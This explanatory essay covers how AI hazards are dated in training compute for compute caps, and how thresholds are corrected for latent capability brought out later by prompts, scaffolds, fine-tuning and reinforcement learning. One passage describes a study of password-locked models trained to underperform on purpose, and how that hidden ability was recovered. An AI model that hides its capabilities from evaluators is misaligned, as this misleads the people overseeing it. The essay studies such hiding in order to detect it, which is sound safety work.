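# Methods for adjusting compute-dated capability thresholds for latent capability

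## Dating a hazard in training compute, and why the date moves

A compute-dated capability threshold is an estimate of how much computation it takes to train an AI model with a particular hazardous ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. An analyst produces the estimate by testing many models for the ability and taking the smallest amount of training computation among those that pass. Governments and researchers are interested in these figures because computation is one of the few ingredients of AI that an outsider can measure, which makes it a natural quantity for a law or treaty to limit.

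The figure tends to be too high. Users and researchers keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after training ends, so a model that failed the test at its release may pass a year or two later. If it does, the hazard needed less training compute than the first tests suggested.

### Training compute, and what people add afterwards

In AI policy, "compute" usually means the number of arithmetic operations chips perform for a task. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, operations per second, the usual measure of a chip, would be the car's speed. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. These numbers are so large that people write them as powers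 of ten and measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines the model with methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

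A little post-training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three successive Claude Sonnet models, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind, shows a larger jump. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1-high was GPT-4o with more time to reason before answering and extra training in reasoning that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

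Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, often counted in tokens. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a user can use more by letting the model reason longer or by asking the same question many times and keeping the best reply. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers applied a new technique for using inference compute.

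People also build scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which it can try something, look at the result and try again. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which Goemans and colleagues describe, connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such system to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do, whether through better prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more inference compute. Latent capability is what a trained model could do with better elicitation but has not yet shown. A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a finished model at a small fraction of its training cost. The term is easy to confuse with post-training, the developer's second stage of training, which is part of making the model and happens before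 release. Anyone with suitable access can apply an enhancement to the finished model, even years later.

### How a hazard gets a date

The analyst chooses a test whose tasks stand in for the hazard and sets a danger score, which is the score taken to show that a model has the hazardous capability. The analyst then lists the available models with their scores and training compute. The dated threshold is the lowest training compute among the models that reach the danger score.

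A little notation shows why the figure depends on when the analyst works it out. Let C_i be the training compute of model i, let s_i(t) be the best score that anyone has obtained from that model by date t, and let d be the danger score. The dated threshold at t is then

T(t) = the smallest C_i for which s_i(t) ≥ d.

A model's best known score can rise as people learn to use it better, but it cannot fall. New models can be added to the list, and old results stay on it. So, unless somebody finds a mistake in a score or a compute estimate, T(t) can only fall or stay the same.

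Dating a hazard in training compute means finding the amount of compute at which performance jumps on a relevant test, such as a test of network intrusion. Arithmetic, a harmless skill, can be dated the same way. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its smaller models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, performance jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale.

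Anyone who wants to cap training compute needs a dated threshold, which translates a worry about a capability into a number of operations. They can then set the cap somewhere below that number. A capability can't be tested until the model exists, by which time the thing the cap was meant to prevent may already have happened. Compute is easier to police because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Epoch AI adds that compute is also comparable across organisations.

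Getting the number right matters more for a cap than for most existing laws. The law-journal article recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. If that filter is set too high, some models escape a review they should have had, though other rules may still catch them. Developers could lawfully train models with the capability a cap was meant to prevent if the cap is set too high.

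A figure that is too high is harder to correct than one that is too low. If the figure is too low, the cap blocks harmless and useful models, which is a real loss, but officials can raise the cap once further tests show that there was room. If it is too high, developers can train hazardous models without anyone recognising them as hazardous, perhaps until an outsider happens on the right scaffold. Lowering the cap then stops new models but leaves the existing ones in place. Where a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, copies may already be on thousands of machines. A cap based on too high a figure invites both what Goemans and colleagues call "elicitation failure", a developer's growing difficulty in drawing out what a model can do, and what they call "overhang cost", the expected harm of missing a capability.

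### An invented example

The models, scores and test in this example are invented. Testers give three models, A, B and C, a test of one hazardous skill when each is released. A score of 50% or higher counts as dangerous. In December 2026 they retest A and B with newer elicitation methods, leaving the models' training compute unchanged.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score at release | Score in December 2026 |
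|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^24 | 20% | 31% |
| B | 10^25 | 38% | 53% |
| C | 10^26 | 56% | no retest: already above 50% |

Only C reaches 50% on the release scores, so the hazard dates to 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a government relies on this and caps training just below 10^26. In December B scores 53%, and the dated threshold drops to 10^25. Under the cap, any developer could have kept training models of B's size or larger.

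### Spacing error and elicitation error

The original figure of 10^26 was wrong for two separate reasons.

The reported figure was too high partly because nobody had trained a model between B and C. The least compute at which a model could have reached 50% at that time probably lay between the two, but a method that uses only existing models has to report the next one up. The size of this spacing error can be estimated by plotting the release scores against the logarithm of training compute. The three points fall on a straight line that climbs 18 percentage points for each order of magnitude. B scored 38%, which is 12 points short of the danger score, so the line reaches 50% at 12/18 of an order of magnitude above B's 10^25. That is 10^25.67, or about 4.6×10^25. The reported figure was therefore about 2.2 times too high even if every model had shown its full ability on the first day.

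The other reason is elicitation error, meaning that the first tests did not measure the models' full ability. By December, better elicitation had revealed 15 points of B's hidden ability. On the straight-line estimate, the danger score lay at 4.6×10^25 FLOP with the methods available at release. With the December methods it lies at 10^25 FLOP or below, since B has passed. Better elicitation therefore lowered the crossing point by a factor of at least 4.6. The factor could be larger because B passed by three points, and a somewhat smaller model might also have passed.

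The two errors also have different remedies. A developer could have reduced the spacing error from the start by training one more model, at 5×10^25 FLOP. The line predicts that this model would score just over 50%, which would have halved the dated threshold without changing the assessment of B. Retesting B corrects the elicitation error as far as current methods allow, but it also opens a new gap between A and B.

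The spacing error also has a known maximum. If scores rise with compute, the crossing point at release lay above B and no higher than C, so the error was at most a factor of ten. The straight line narrows this range, but it is an assumption. GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed near zero and then jumped, and a hazard that did the same could begin anywhere between B and C. The release scores set no such limit on the elicitation error, because the analyst cannot tell from 20, 38 and 56 whether B will stop at 40% or rise to 70%.

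Researchers disagree about how large the elicitation error is for real models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them on identical training compute, and similar cases are easy to find. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a model after release, and that methods for building good scaffolds spread freely once known. They recommend testing deployed models again whenever a new technique appears, as the testers in the example did. But they also raise an objection to their own case, which is that the underlying model may still limit what any scaffold or inference budget can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier of their day. If the objection held in full, old and small models would have little latent capability, and dated thresholds would barely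 move after release. Goemans and colleagues reply that frontier models may remain the most capable while more and more people gain the means to do dangerous things with lesser ones. This reply is the important one for a cap on compute, because a cap depends on the smallest model that can cross the capability threshold.

The dated threshold T(t) can also fall because someone trains a new model with a better recipe and reaches 50% with less compute than B used. Such a fall is not evidence that B or any other old model had a latent capability.

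### Errors in the compute figures and in the test

So far, the numbers in the table have been treated as exact, but for real models the compute figures are often estimates, and people disagree about what they should include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard, with most estimates covering only the final pre-training run while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This made little difference when the Act was drafted because, according to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90–99% of the total. The difference matters more as developers put more compute into reasoning training.

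Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", is even harder to count. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training would date nearly the same capability to about one-thirtieth of the teacher's compute. An analyst has to choose one rule and apply it to every model. In the invented example, the compute column counts all the operations the developer used in both stages of training before release.

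Developers seldom publish their training compute totals, and outside estimates can be several times too high or too low. Radar Digital reports that in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the thread, had earlier guessed 3×10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models and now thought that several of them probably fell below 10^26. If the training compute of the first model to reach a danger score were overestimated threefold, the dated threshold would be three times too high and could miss dangerous models, even before accounting for elicitation.

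The test also introduces error. If it had 100 independent questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in compute on the release line. The choice of danger score matters too. If the analyst had picked 55% instead of 50%, B would still have fallen short in December, and the hazard would still date to 10^26. All-or-nothing scoring has also long been disputed. Some researchers hold that sudden leaps in capability, like GPT-3's in arithmetic, come from marking answers simply right or wrong, and that a measure with partial credit would show steady improvement. The law-journal article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the meaningful ones, because people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes, and a near miss in an attempted network intrusion is still a failure.

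### Three ways to correct the figure

Better records and tests would reduce those errors, but latent capability requires a correction to the dated threshold itself. There are three main candidate corrections.

A fixed discount divides the dated threshold by a single factor. This factor usually comes from measurements of compute-equivalent gain, which is how much training compute would have to rise to match an enhancement's effect on a test.

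A second method is to return to the scores and plot, for each level of training compute, the best result known so far among models at or below that level. The hazard is then dated to the compute level where this curve crosses the danger score. This method also corrects part of the spacing error.

A forecast bound uses predicted gains in elicitation to set a lower limit on where the dated threshold may move by some future date, such as the year a cap comes up for review.

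## Which later gains count as latent capability

All three corrections depend on how much a released model's best known score rises as methods improve. The model's pre-training stays fixed, so the quantity to estimate is the change in s_i(t) over time for a single model i. In the invented example, this is model B's rise from 38% to 53%.

Real test results often include two kinds of apparent gain that an analyst has to exclude when measuring B's latent capability. The first comes from newer models, so it is not evidence about B. The second comes from B, but only after so much further training that the result is in effect a new model.

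### Old models and new models

Progress in AI comes from both better models and better ways of using them. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos separate it into three trends: an old model with new methods, a new model with old methods, and a new model with new methods. They were contributing to SaferAI's risk assessments and wanted to know how much more capable an open or stolen model might become after its release.

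Suppose that in 2026 a developer trains a fourth model, D, with the same 10^25 FLOP as B but a better training recipe, such as cleaner data. Testers evaluate both models twice, once with the methods available when B came out and once with the December methods.

| Model (both 10^25 FLOP) | Methods from B's release | December 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| B, the old model | 38% | 53% |
| D, the new model | 47% | 60% |

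The old model gains 15 points from new methods, and only this trend measures B's latent capability. Changing only the model adds 9 points. Changing both adds 22, the gain most people would notice, because developers usually launch new models with the latest methods.

An analyst who had only B's release score and D's December score might credit B with 22 points of latent capability. The release line rises 18 points per order of magnitude of training compute, so 22 points correspond to a factor of 17 in compute. B's true gain of 15 points corresponds to a factor of 6.8, so the correction would be about two and a half times as large as it should be.

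OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, is a real example of a better recipe. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared its first and second versions, which differ only in their training text, matching them by how well each predicted the same held-out text. The second version rose above chance earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on a test of common sense. This is evidence that the second version's training data was better, but it doesn't show that anyone could have got a better score out of the first version.

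Lifland and colleagues estimate that compute-equivalent gain grows by roughly an order of magnitude a year, but this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork because researchers have seldom published tests of many enhancements on one unchanged model.

Better recipes still matter to a government that caps future training, because developers under the cap will use the newest recipe available. Between models A and B, the December scores rise 22 points per order of magnitude of training compute. If smaller models follow the same slope, B's recipe reaches the danger score of 50% at about 7.3×10^24 FLOP and D's at about 3.5×10^24. A cap between those two figures would stop dangerous models built on B's recipe but allow some built on D's.

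Officials have more time to deal with a better recipe than with latent capability, because latent capability is in models that people already have, while a recipe does no harm until someone trains another model with it. The government can lower the cap before that happens if it learns of the recipe early enough. A government needs to consider only latent capability when deciding what to do about published weights, but when it sets a cap on future training it needs to allow for both without counting either twice. For example, once D is in the analyst's list of models, the dated threshold already reflects D's recipe.

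### How much an enhancement may cost

With enough further training, B could become as capable as C, but this would be little evidence of how capable a model can be made with 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues therefore count something as a post-training enhancement only if its one-time cost is at most 10% of the original training cost and it multiplies the cost of inference by at most 100. In a footnote, they call these numbers "very arbitrary" and say the right inference limit depends on who is using the model and for what.

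The training limit is easier to defend for dating a hazard than they suggest. If someone fine-tunes B using 10% of its training compute and B then passes, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, so the date hardly changes. A limit of 5% or 20% would work almost as well, since either would change the date by much less than the usual error in a compute estimate. If someone instead used another 9×10^25 FLOP, the total would equal C's training compute, and the result would be evidence about capability at 10^26 FLOP.

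Most known techniques cost far less than 10%. These are some of the rough figures that Lifland and colleagues collected:

| Technique | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost, as a multiple of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought: ask the model to write out its reasoning | none | 10 |
| WebGPT: fine-tune the model to use a web browser | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Verification: train a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | about 0.05% | 200 |
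| InstructGPT: fine-tune on human instructions and preferences | about 0.3% | 1 |
| Learning from a teacher: fine-tune on a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | 1 |
| LATS: copies of the model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | none | about 160 |

Verification and LATS both exceed the inference limit, though Lifland and colleagues include them in their totals. It is hard to decide where to set such a limit. Inference doesn't add to a model's training compute, so the model's position on the compute axis stays the same however much inference it uses. A company with millions of users may be unable to afford even ten times the usual cost per answer, while a criminal who needs one successful break-in might pay ten thousand times. The analyst should at least report the inference budget alongside each score.

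If Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI made o1-high from GPT-4o is right, the extra training falls within the training limit. In that case, o1-high's higher score on GPQA Diamond would count as latent capability in GPT-4o, provided its longer reasoning also stayed within the inference limit.

Even generous limits leave some tasks out of reach for small models. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible to find enhancements that would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They estimate that enhancements could improve GPT-2 at that task by less than four orders of magnitude more training compute would.

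### Eliciting and teaching

A gain that takes little compute may still be something the model has newly learned. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a test based on a model's accessible support, which is what the model can practically produce within a finite budget. Elicitation makes some of that behaviour more likely, while teaching, which the paper calls capability creation, adds new behaviour to it. The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so in principle even a weak model could write a working computer virus by luck.

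Their mathematics shows how elicitation can look like teaching. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn a reward R, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. If p(y) was the original probability of an answer y, the ideal result of the training is a new probability

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose a wrong answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and only the right one earns a reward, of 1. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once 1/β exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. Testers who tried the original model a few times would have missed the ability, even though training only made an existing answer more common. If the right answer had started with a probability of zero, no reward could have made it more likely.

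If anyone can push B over the danger score for 1% of its training cost, B is a danger whether the extra training revealed the skill or taught it. The best reason for a government to care about the difference is that it helps predict who will be able to achieve the gain, and how soon. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with very little data and compute, whereas teaching an absent one requires more information and the barrier is more predictable. For a dated threshold, it therefore makes sense to decide which gains count by their cost, and to use the distinction to judge how likely each gain is.

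Gains from a new prompt are the easiest to classify. They count as latent capability because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. A gain doesn't count if the prompt contains the solution, because the score then depends on what the tester knows.

Scaffolds are a less clear case because a model with tools can do things it cannot do alone. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. Unless the model remembers the answer, it must search for the director's name and then search for that person's nationality. A model limited to one search will fail however often it tries. A scaffold that allows two searches adds a capability, but its gains should still count, because a cap is meant to limit what people can do with a model of a given size. Gains should not count if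 the scaffold passes the hard part of the task to a stronger model, because the hazard then also depends on the stronger model's training compute.

### What fine-tuning reveals

Fine-tuning on examples of a task could either elicit a capability the model already has or teach it a new one, and researchers have tried to tell the two apart by measuring how much information the model needs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a small, random subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Modern models have billions of parameters, so these models must already have had most of what they needed for the task.

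A low score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of safety. If full fine-tuning would take B from 38% to 60%, changing a hundred parameters might take it as far as 49%, one point short of the danger score. The result doesn't show that the computation is equally small, because finding the right values for those few parameters still requires collecting examples and running the whole model. It also doesn't show how much of the score after full fine-tuning was already latent, since it measures progress towards that score.

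Excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues developed, addresses the last point more directly. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher works out how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. An answer that the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After training, the researcher adds up the bits and subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

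EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n × L,

where ℓ_i is the cost of answer i before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average cost on new examples. If 1,000 answers cost 400 bits during training and the finished model needs 0.1 bits for each new one, the model has absorbed 400 − 100 = 300 bits of information that it can use on new cases.

When training elicits a skill the model already has, the first examples show the model what the task is and later ones add less and less, so the EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. When training teaches a skill the model lacks, the EDL per example can rise at first, because the model needs several pieces of knowledge before any of them help with new cases. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, and includes cases in which a few bits from a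 single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

An experiment by Donoway and colleagues strengthens the case for a causal explanation. They first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then trained it on the target task. Training on the target task had previously looked like teaching, but now it looked like eliciting and needed about 10 to 100 times less information. Companion experiments covered Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Random labels, which contain nothing to learn, gave an EDL close to zero.

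An analyst could apply the same procedure to B by fine-tuning it on the hazardous skill with datasets of several sizes. If the EDL per example fell from the start, the analyst would be wise to assume that others will soon find an easy way to reach the same score, perhaps with only a prompt. If it rose at first, the danger would depend more on who has the training data. The method so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked answers, and its results depend on the training algorithm. It also requires a good set of examples of the hazardous skill, which may be difficult or unwise to assemble.

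Snell and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes the point of emergence, the model size at which scores first rise above chance. They used partly trained OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning moved this point towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The shift grew as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples, so each further step took many more examples than the last.

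These results suggest that a dated threshold should be reported with the amount of fine-tuning the testers did. A compute threshold based on prompted models will usually be too high, by an amount that depends on the data available for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues could predict the emergence of prompted ability from models trained with about 4 times less compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about 2 times less on two other tests. Those factors are not suitable as discounts on a threshold, because they measure how far ahead the forecast worked and concern the point where a model first beats chance, which may be far below a score that indicates danger.

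Snell and colleagues also tried LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Without fine-tuning, its three sizes solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning again shifted emergence towards weaker models. They predicted that Meta would have needed a model of about 325 billion parameters to see emergence without it, compared with 70 billion for the largest LLaMA 2, but they had no model that large to test the prediction. They could not say whether fine-tuning had surfaced a latent ability or sped up the learning of a new one. Some of the gain was trivial. Always giving the most common answer from the GSM8K training set scores 2.6%, and a model can pick up habits like this without learning any mathematics.

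Unlike the experiments above, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used models whose hidden abilities were known for certain, because they had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Some of the models had a second kind of lock that was harder to break. Without the password, prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked on models with the harder lock. A deliberately hidden ability may behave differently from one that nobody has thought to elicit, but the result is a good reason not to clear an old model based on prompting alone.

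### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation usually passes the compute test, using about 2.5% as much as the student's original training in Lifland and colleagues' example. They still give it no weight in their totals because it requires a substantially bigger model as teacher. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation from a stronger teacher could enable a model to solve problems that the original model couldn't solve even with many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that a student's capability grew only when the teacher supplied new knowledge. Copying the teacher's style of reasoning made the student more accurate but did not increase its capability.

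When estimating latent capability, an analyst should normally leave out gains that depend on a teacher model's extra knowledge and count them as gains from better recipes. Leaving them out of the cap as well would be dangerous, because anyone with access to an existing strong model can use it as a teacher.

### Reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it mostly strengthens behaviour that pre-training left latent in the model. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked examples, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. According to the article, post-training can also teach new skills, but eliciting existing ones will probably remain much more efficient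 in the near future.

One way to check whether a gain from later training was latent is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If the original model catches up with the trained one when both have many attempts, the training probably made existing solutions more common.

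Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the original model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 of the hardest school problems it solved. In the later paper *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning similarly raised a Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In tests of factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the gap between trained and original models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

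The results differ when a model has to act over many steps. Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a set of documents. On 100 new questions that required one search to build on another, the trained model solved 5 that the original missed in 64 attempts, and missed 1 that the original solved. This is only slight evidence of a new capability. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The original model would also, more often than not, fail all 64 attempts at a problem that it solves 1% of the time. The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions is clearer. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 9 of the new questions that the fine-tuned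 model missed, and missed only 1 that the fine-tuned model solved.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect, in which a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts is few, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for gains of this kind. The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, provided each attempt allowed enough steps. Yet in a programming task, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations. It was stronger at recovering from mistakes, finishing the task 38.5% of the time after an error was inserted, compared with 22.9% for the original model. Most of the trained agent's individual actions were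 plausible under the original model, but the original would rarely have produced a whole successful sequence. For example, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time completes all 20 only about 1% of the time.

The amount of compute used again decides most cases for the correction. A gain from a reinforcement-learning run within the 10% limit counts, even if the model learned something new. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the result is a new model, and an analyst should add that compute to its total. The evidence on long tasks also affects how to test old models. For a hazard that a model can produce in a single answer, sampling B hundreds of times indicates roughly what a modest amount of reinforcement learning could bring out. For a hazard that takes many dependent steps, such as breaking into a network, the analyst may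 have to do the training to find out.

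## Fixed compute-equivalent discounts

Better elicitation raised model B's score by 15 points, but a cap on training compute needs a number of operations. A fixed discount converts one into the other with a single division:

corrected threshold = T / G,

where T is the dated threshold and G is the compute-equivalent gain. If new elicitation methods are worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a hazard first dated to 10^26 FLOP moves down to 2×10^25.

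### Measuring the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
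4. Divide to get the gain, C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers trained all the models compute-optimally, meaning that no smaller amount of compute could have produced the same score.

For B, C is 10^25 FLOP, p is 38% and p* is 53%. The release line reaches 53% at about 6.8×10^25 FLOP, so B's gain is 6.8. By the same method, A's rise from 20% to 31% is a gain of 4.1.

Dividing by G shifts the whole curve of scores against compute to the left. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* depicts better training software as the same kind of shift. The shift is exact only if the gain is the same at every scale. As Davidson and colleagues point out, one could equally well define the gain as the compute an enhancement saves at equal performance, and the two definitions disagree when the gain varies with scale.

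The two measures of B's gain differ in the invented example. On the line through the December scores of A and B, a model could match B's original 38% using 4.8 times less compute than B. Measured as extra compute, B's gain is a factor of 6.8.

For a dated threshold, the relevant reduction in compute is the one at the danger score of 50%. The release line reaches that score at 4.6×10^25 FLOP and the December line at 7.3×10^24 FLOP, a 6.4-fold reduction. B's gain is close to 6.4 because its December score is close to 50%, while A's gain is well below 6.4. An analyst who can retest only one model should choose one that is likely to score near the danger score when retested.

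Applying a gain measured on small models to large ones is risky. Davidson and colleagues calculate each gain at the scale of the original experiment and avoid extrapolating it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem for training methods with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might give a gain of 1.1x in a 10^20 FLOP training run and 4x in a 10^25 FLOP run.

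### Why many published gains are lower bounds

Step 3 is the difficult one because it requires the compute of a model that may not exist. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement did better than a larger model without it.

Verification is one such case. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that used a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so matching the small model without a verifier would take more than 26 times its compute. The results don't show how much more, so the gain can only be given as "above 26".

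A lower bound on the gain gives only an upper bound on the corrected threshold. If a hazard first appears at 10^26 FLOP and the gain is more than 26-fold, the corrected threshold is below about 3.8×10^24 FLOP. A government cap set just under that may still be too high.

Publication habits, however, can inflate these figures. Lifland and colleagues call them soft lower bounds and warn that researchers tend to showcase the tasks on which their method does best. A gain reported as "above 26" on a favourable test could easily be less than 26 on the test an analyst cares about.

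Comparing pairs of models may also produce no lower bound. In December, A scores 31%, below B's 38% at release, and B scores 53%, below C's 56%. No enhanced model has overtaken a larger one, so the comparison shows only that both gains are below 10. When an enhanced model comes close to a larger one, Davidson and colleagues allow the ratio of the two models' compute as a rough estimate of the gain. That would give B a gain of 10, about one and a half times too large. They prefer a fitted curve when there are at least three model sizes and the fit is good, as it is for A, B and C.

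### Estimating a gain from two model sizes

If scores are available for only two model sizes, the analyst can draw a straight line between them on a logarithmic scale. Suppose R times more training compute adds s points to the score and the enhancement adds e points. The enhancement is then worth e/s of the step from the small model to the large one. Since that step multiplies compute by R, the gain is

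G = R^(e/s).

Majority voting is a real case. The user asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. Lifland and colleagues compared its effect with the difference between two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, on several sets of questions. PaLM took about 7 times as much compute to train. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, majority voting added 9 points and the step from LaMDA to PaLM added 25, so the gain was

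G = 7^(9/25) ≈ 2.

On GSM8K the same calculation gave about 1.7.

The two models belong to different families, so compute may not explain all 25 points. If PaLM's design and data accounted for 10 of them, only 15 would come from compute, and the gain would be 7^(9/15), or about 3.2. Attributing all 25 points to compute would then understate the gain.

The formula works best as a local approximation, when the enhancement's effect is smaller than the effect of the step in compute, and becomes unreliable when the exponent is well above 1. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the LATS scaffold scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which used about ten times more compute, added 15 points. The formula therefore gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. This assumes that a trend based on two models continues for another 1.6 orders of magnitude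 of compute beyond GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues, who calculated this figure, call it very uncertain.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. They wanted a broadly representative set, not a complete one, and took the results for each enhancement from a single paper. For each test, they normally kept the pair of models that gave the highest gain. They reported the tests they considered most representative.

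Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute. The individual figures come from very different kinds of comparison:

- **Chain of thought: above 9 on many tests.** On two sets of mathematics problems, asking a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters to write out its reasoning helped more than scaling it up to 540 billion.
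- **LATS: above 10 on a programming test.** GPT-3.5 with this scaffold did better than GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the factor of 10 rests on outside estimates.
- **InstructGPT: above 3,900 at following instructions, and no gain on many language tests.** OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, which improved it more than a 30-fold increase in size, and then on human preferences, which improved it more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the two gives 3,900.

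The InstructGPT figure shows why the largest estimate in such a list is a poor choice of discount. It is based on which answers human raters preferred, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that raters prefer. Dividing the invented threshold of 4.6×10^25 FLOP by 3,900 also gives 1.2×10^22 FLOP, which is less than the training compute of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021.

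Davidson and colleagues do not have high confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together are informative about the typical benefit. That seems fair for the period they studied. The lower bounds understate the gains and the choice of favourable tests overstates them, and there is no good way to tell which effect is stronger.

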